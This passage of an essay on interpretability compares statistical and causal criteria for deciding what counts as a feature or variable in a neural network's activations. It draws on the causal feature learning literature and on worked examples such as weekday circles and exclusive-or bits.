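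The theorem does not connect the statistical criterion to the causal one. The observational partition is defined using the network's output, whereas the separability and mixture indices use only the activations, and the theorem does not relate these indices to the causal partition. For the unread weekday circle, the indices don't depend on the output, but the observational partition does. It has one group if the weekday is independent of everything that affects the answer, and more than one if weekends are correlated with particular colours.

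The measure-zero exceptions also deserve more attention in a network than in nature, because the weights come from training and researchers choose the prompts. Suppose a bit in the subspace raises the chance of "yes" by 0.20, and a bit elsewhere that always matches it lowers the chance by 0.20. "Yes" is then equally likely for both values of the first bit, but swapping that bit alone has a clear effect. If the second effect is 0.21 instead, the chances differ by 0.01 and the theorem applies again. But distinguishing this near-cancellation from an exact one takes about 20,000 examples of each value, the number at which the difference reaches two standard errors.

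A different exception arises when the output is the exclusive-or of p and q, the subspace holds only p, and q is in the rest of the activation. If q is true on exactly half of inputs, the output is 1 half the time whether we set p to true or false. The causal partition therefore puts both values of p in one group, even though changing p always flips the output. If q were true on 60% of inputs, the output would be 1 with probability 0.4 after we set p to true and 0.6 after we set it to false, and the partition would separate the two values. An exact half is rare in natural data, but researchers create it when they balance a test set. Comparing outputs pair by pair, as interchange intervention accuracy does, avoids the problem.

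The theorem also covers only discrete groups, so it doesn't apply to a quantity like temperature, where every value can have its own effect. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) extends it to continuous outcomes by dividing the outcome into intervals and comparing the probability of each interval. (In the paper's informal summary, the causal partition refines the observational one, but in its formal theorem, as in Chalupka's, the causal partition coarsens the observational one.) Someone could treat a network's output scores in the same way, but they would have to choose the intervals.

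### Groups of values and groups of dimensions

The theorem groups values, not dimensions, which is its main limit for deciding whether a subspace is one variable. The counting component gives the weekday plane seven causal groups whether we call the plane one variable with seven values or two coordinates that jointly pick out a day. In the network with the French texts, the causal partition has four groups, which we can label by the two original bits or by the sum and the difference.

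The 2016 paper adds a condition for when a causal partition splits into separate variables. Two causes c₁ and c₂, with effects e₁ and e₂, are non-interacting if

P(e₁, e₂ | do(c₁, c₂)) = P(e₁ | do(c₁)) × P(e₂ | do(c₂)),

where "do" means setting a cause by intervention. In the simulated neurons, an image with both bars produces both the pulse and the rhythm with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the bars qualify. Chalupka and colleagues point out that almost no system can be split like this, so finding such a split is strong evidence for independent mechanisms.

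Each cause must also have a definite effect. Total cholesterol is Chalupka's example of one that doesn't, because it is the sum of a kind that causes heart disease and a kind that prevents it. Telling a patient to lower the total is ambiguous, since the result depends on which kind falls.

Setting the sum of the two French bits to zero also doesn't determine the language of the next word, because a sum of zero can mean an English text about France or a French text about Quebec. Setting either original bit has a definite effect, and the two bits don't interact. Requiring a definite effect therefore picks out the right axes however often the bits agree. Additivity can't identify these axes if the two outputs are linear in the plane's coordinates, because the effects then add along every pair of perpendicular axes.

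But more than one pair of variables can meet the condition. In the extended exclusive-or network, p and q qualify as non-interacting causes of the answers to "Is p true?" and "Is q true?" Similarly, p and "the bits differ" qualify for the answers to "Is p true?" and "Do the bits differ?", and q and "the bits differ" qualify for the answers to "Is q true?" and "Do the bits differ?" Each pair identifies all four states of the plane. Only p and q lie along perpendicular directions, so a tester who swaps subspaces will find that pair and miss the other two. Without the restriction to subspaces, the network's behaviour doesn't determine which pair to choose.

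## Which criterion should settle what counts as a feature

The two criteria can give different answers even when we know every weight in the network, as they do for the weekday circle that nothing in the network uses. More measurements won't settle this. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, so we have to decide what representing something requires.

A property might count as a feature if the network uses it, if the activations show the right pattern, or only if both are true. The criterion might also depend on what the description is for. The table shows what each of these four views implies for three of the constructed networks.

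| View | Weekday circle used for counting | Two bits that feed an exclusive-or | Weekday circle that nothing reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role decides | One variable with seven values | Two variables, or one in a coarser description | No variable |
| Statistics decides | One feature | Two features | One feature |
| Statistics proposes, swaps test | One variable | Two variables | A pattern, but not a variable |
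| Purpose decides | Seven values for counting, two for spotting weekends | One variable if only the answer matters | Nothing for someone predicting answers, one variable for someone reading off the day |

### Features as explanations of behaviour

Researchers usually posit a feature to explain something the network does. If a feature has to explain behavior, a pattern that makes no difference to the output doesn't qualify. Geiger and colleagues treat computational explanations as causal, meaning that these explanations describe what would happen if things were different. Geiger and colleagues also adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property.

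The circle used for counting meets all three. Its position shows which day the text mentions, and later layers count forward from it. If a question about Monday put the activation at Tuesday's point, the network would answer "two days from Monday" with "Thursday", and we could trace the error to a misrepresented day. The unread circle carries the same information, but the network doesn't use it, so a misplaced point on it would never cause a mistake.

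Anyone who holds this view must therefore say that the unread circle doesn't represent the weekday, although a researcher could read the day from it perfectly. They must also accept that if someone retrained only the later layers and these began to use the circle, it would start to represent the weekday, even though every activation in its own layer stayed the same. This isn't so strange, since a number on a slip of paper becomes a password when someone sets a lock to it. Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to help predict what a network will do after further training, which is a reason to record the unread circle even if it isn't yet a variable.

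A more serious problem is that causal role may not tell us which variables to use. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, raises this problem for James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which also relies on interventions. She argues that the account constrains variables too little, so it either can't prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or favors explanations that are too abstract. For the weekday network, a list of all the activation's numbers predicts the answer at least as well as the day does. So does a variable defined as "whatever makes the network answer Thursday", which explains almost nothing. Another form of the problem is the theorem that sufficiently flexible maps can match a network to any algorithm that solves its task.

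Choosing the most accurate causal model doesn't settle what counts as a feature. A causal model that included all 18 of Mistral 7B's mistakes on the weekday questions would match the network better than one that does correct calendar arithmetic. But if every mistake is part of the algorithm, nothing the network does counts as getting the day wrong. Geiger and colleagues discuss the general problem and conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on sometimes preferring a less accurate description, perhaps because it is simpler.

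Geiger and colleagues respond to the charge of triviality by accepting that implementing an algorithm is easy but denying that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network does on untried inputs. For example, a network that checks whether a price lies between two limits might receive the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. If the network processes the new input as an instance of the same problem, a causal model with variables for the limit checks predicts its answer. A lookup table built from the original inputs cannot, because it has no entry for the new one. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

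This deals well with the lookup table. But it adds a requirement that interventions on the original inputs can't supply, and it doesn't help choose between two descriptions that make the same predictions everywhere.

### Two pairs of axes for one plane

Rotating the axes produces exactly such a pair of descriptions. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, studies a slightly more general case with two particles on a line. Their positions, P₁ and P₂, are independent, and neither affects the other. One can replace them with

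C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂

and still say everything that the positions could say.

If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, which makes C and D look like artificial mixtures of the positions. But setting C to 4 while keeping D at 8 moves the particles to 0 and 4, which makes the positions look like mixtures of C and D.

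Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, compares this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In one version, something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but a person who started with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green". Eberhardt extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. He then asks how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose. Caltech's *causal & statistical inference* page, which summarises his work, also describes an example in which even exhaustive experiments leave the causal structure undetermined.

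This freedom does no harm for the weekday circle, because the plane is one variable and we don't need to identify the right axes. It matters when we want to split a plane into separate variables. If the plane holds two bits, p and q, an intervention on either is also a joint intervention on their sum and difference, and both descriptions predict the same results.

Location is an obvious tie-breaker for the particles, because the two positions belong to different places and C and D don't. Spirtes doubts that location helps in general. Inflation and GDP, for example, don't occupy separate regions of space. Directions in an activation don't either, since p, q, their sum and their difference can all involve the same 768 numbers.

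Independence is a more useful criterion. C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and nothing else causes both, so a researcher who used them would look for a common cause that doesn't exist. Spirtes calls some variables "wrong" mainly because they make causal inference harder. But in a linear Gaussian system, infinitely many sets of variables are independent, whereas two independent fair bits stay independent only along their original axes.

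A network also has a causal tie-breaker, which the particles lack because nothing reads their positions. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, gives hypothetical numbers for the total cholesterol example. A medium total can mean high LDL (the harmful kind) and low HDL (the protective kind), or the reverse. Setting the total to medium gives a 0.8 chance of heart disease in the first case and 0.1 in the second, while the population rate is 0.48. A randomised trial would produce a single figure, with no sign that the result depends on how the doctors changed the total.

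They then change the numbers so that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with chances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for low, medium and high totals. Setting the total now has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on another disease that depends only on HDL. Whether total cholesterol is a good variable therefore depends on which disease it is used to explain.

The same reasoning led to the original axes for the two French bits, each of which has its own reader. It would lead to the same axes even if the activations formed a round Gaussian cloud, where statistical independence can't distinguish one pair of axes from another.

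For the exclusive-or, however, the result depends on what else the network does. If it outputs only whether the bits differ, making them differ has the same effect whichever bit we change. Anyone who uses causal role as the criterion must then accept "the bits differ" as an adequate variable, alongside the more detailed description with p and q. If another component also reports p, the intervention becomes ambiguous, because we could make the bits differ by changing either p or q, and the two changes have different effects. Spirtes uses nearly the same example and finds no reason to prefer either change.

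Woodward and others conclude that a variable is suitable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. Dong examines this constraint in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl objects to making a variable's causal effect depend on how the variable is changed. Diet and exercise may both reduce obesity but affect mortality differently, yet Pearl defines the effect of obesity itself by a hypothetical, minimal intervention that changes obesity and leaves everything else intact.

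Researchers can make a minimal intervention on a network by writing a new value into one coordinate and leaving the others unchanged, but they first have to specify the other coordinates. Suppose a network represents two bits, p and q, and both are true. Making p false while holding q fixed leaves q true, but making p false while holding the difference between the bits fixed makes both false. Spirtes argues that, in general, whether an action changes only one variable depends on which other variables are in the description. An interchange intervention on a subspace holds the perpendicular directions fixed, which is a convention that could be wrong for a particular network.

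### Patterns that are there before anyone intervenes

The main attraction of a statistical criterion is that nobody has to choose a task or write prompts for it, so the description of a layer is the same whether a researcher wants to study counting or weekends. As in the particle example, choosing independent variables also spares researchers from explaining correlations that they created themselves.

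On this view, the unread circle is a feature in the same sense as the circle the network uses. A defender of the view can accept this by distinguishing what a network represents from what it uses. The distinction is reasonable, and it would let a researcher say that GPT-2 represents weekdays in a circle without first finding out what the circle is for.

But under this criterion, a network very easily counts as representing a feature. Suppose a network receives the seven weekdays already arranged in a circle, and its first layer multiplies them by a random invertible matrix. The circle becomes an ellipse. Its mixture index is still 2/7, because stretching the plane doesn't change which points lie near a common line, and its separability index almost always stays at 1.95 bits. We would have to credit the random layer with an irreducible weekday feature, although the structure came entirely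 from the input.

Grouping data by appearance can also miss the variables that matter. Caltech's page describes a study in which Chalupka, Bischoff, Perona and Eberhardt looked for large-scale patterns in wind and sea temperature over the equatorial Pacific. They grouped temperature patterns by their relation to the wind, and two of the resulting groups were El Niño and La Niña, the unusually warm and cool states of that ocean. Clustering the temperatures alone, or the temperatures and winds together, didn't find El Niño.

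This counts against looking only at the shape of one cloud of points, which is all the separability and mixture indices measure, but not against statistics in general, since the successful method also used observations rather than experiments. A defender of statistics could instead use the observational partition, which groups activations by what they predict about the output. That would still require no special prompts and, despite some confounding, would bring the statistical criterion much closer to the causal one.

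The dependence on the choice of text is harder to avoid. The defender's best option is to define features by the training data, because those data shaped the weights and no researcher chose them to suit a hypothesis. The list of features then stays fixed, but it can still contain the wrong axes, such as the sum and difference of the two French bits if the bits usually agreed in the training texts.

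### Evidence for a variable, or part of what a variable is

Causal tests need a restriction on the map between activations and variables, and statistical methods are good at finding patterns without a task, so combining them is natural. Researchers can first fit a plane, curve or surface to the activations and then intervene along it, as Wurgaft and colleagues did with their weekday curve.

In this combination, statistical structure might be evidence that helps us find variables and makes a successful swap more convincing. It might instead be part of the definition of a variable, so that a quantity without the right distribution can't be one.

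The statistical and causal criteria can disagree when the texts change but the weights stay fixed. For the two French bits, a different collection of texts can change which axes the statistics favour, but not the effect of any swap. If the definition of a feature depended on the distribution of texts, the network's variables would change with the texts it was run on. It makes more sense to say that the evidence changed, and that it was misleading in one of the two collections.

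Gaussian planes also support treating statistics as evidence for a feature rather than as part of its definition. Their separability index is 0 even if later layers use only the angle of each point, so that the plane functions as a unit. A statistical definition would then rule out the plane as one variable, but it seems better to say that the statistical search missed a real variable.

The definition of a feature should still take into account which inputs are possible. The weekday circle has seven meaningful points because the inputs mention seven days, and a causal model of the network has to specify which activations stand for which days. Building that model requires knowing the possible inputs but not how common they are, whereas the separability index changes if Mondays become more frequent.

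Suppose every French text is about France and every English text is about somewhere else. Only two of the four combinations of language and country then occur, and statistically there is one variable with two values. A researcher can still swap the language bit alone in a French text and get English words with prices in euros. If earlier layers set the two bits separately, the description with two variables predicts English words and euros for the first English guide to Paris, while the description with one variable makes no prediction. By Geiger and colleagues' standard of generalisation, that is a reason to count two variables even before the guide exists, provided there is evidence about how the earlier layers would handle it.

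So the combined view is most convincing when researchers use statistical tests to find candidate subspaces and causal tests to decide which of them are variables. The independent exclusive-or bits then count as two variables, p and q, and the unread circle doesn't count as one because it fails the causal test. The drawback is that this method will miss any variable whose distribution looks unremarkable, as in the Gaussian example.

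### What the description is for

Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations suit the goals and limits of the people who use them. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, go further and make those goals part of the rule for grouping values. They are responding to the method of Chalupka and colleagues, which groups two values of a cause only if they have exactly the same effect.

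Kinney and Watson give an example about smoking and age at death. In their invented figures, the chance of dying before 50 is 2.6% for people who smoke Marlboro, 2.4% for people who smoke other brands and 0.1% for non-smokers. The older method keeps the brands apart because their effects differ slightly. It also groups death before 50 with death after 90, because the two outcomes happen to be equally likely for each smoking habit. Kinney and Watson think both results are wrong for almost any practical purpose.

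They instead assign a utility u(c, e) to each combination of a cause c and an effect e. The expected utility of setting the cause to c is

Σ u(c, e) P(e | do(c)),

where the sum runs over the possible effects. Two values of the cause go in the same group if both reach the highest expected utility available, or if neither does. In the example, the expected utility is about 1,947 for not smoking, 1,772 for smoking Marlboro and 1,729 for smoking other brands. The two brands therefore form one group. Effects go together only if the person values them equally whatever the cause, so very early and very late deaths stay apart.

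The rule never leaves more than two groups of causes, the best and the rest. If someone only wants a network to answer "Saturday" when asked what comes two days after the day in its weekday plane, Thursday is the best value and the other six days form one group. Someone who wants "Sunday" gets a different variable, with Friday in one group and the other six days in the second. If someone wants the exclusive-or network to answer "yes", the rule groups the four states of the plane by whether the bits differ. All values of the unread circle fall into a single group if the person cares only about the answer.

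These groups are useful for the decision in question, but they omit most of the information needed for the next one. Even in the smoking example, the difference between the two brands would matter if abstaining were not an option. A defender can reply that researchers have many purposes and should keep two values apart if the difference matters for any of them. If we include a purpose for each possible answer, all seven weekdays are separate values again, and the unread circle still has only one group. But this revised rule gives nearly the same result as asking how the network responds to every question of interest, and the utilities have much less effect on the grouping.

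A more radical argument is that every causal variable is irreducibly subjective. Causal methods begin with a set of variables and can't themselves show that it is the right one. To claim that a component makes a model truthful, a researcher first has to define truthfulness, and another researcher may define it differently. Restricting the map to rotations doesn't avoid the problem, because the restriction is also a choice. Statistical methods instead require choosing the data, the measure of distance and the assumption of independence. On this view, a person ultimately has to look at examples and judge whether the variable means what its name suggests. The practical advice is to publish the definition and the labelled examples as well as the code.

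That advice is sound, but the argument conflates choosing a question with answering it. A researcher decides to ask about weekdays, writes the prompts and chooses which answers count as correct, but the network's behavior then determines the result. The horizontal coordinate of the weekday circle fails as a separate variable because swapping it alone produces points that don't correspond to days. Another researcher with the same prompts and the same network will find the same failure. The subjectivity matters more for a label such as "truthfulness", where people disagree about which outputs count, than for weekday arithmetic.

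A feature can be relative to a task and still be real. One component can divide the weekday plane into seven days while another divides it into weekdays and weekends. Both divisions are facts about the weights, and they exist at the same time whether or not anyone asks about them. By contrast, a grouping based on a researcher's utilities can change while the network and all its components stay the same. It shows which differences are worth that researcher's attention, and the network may respond to many others.
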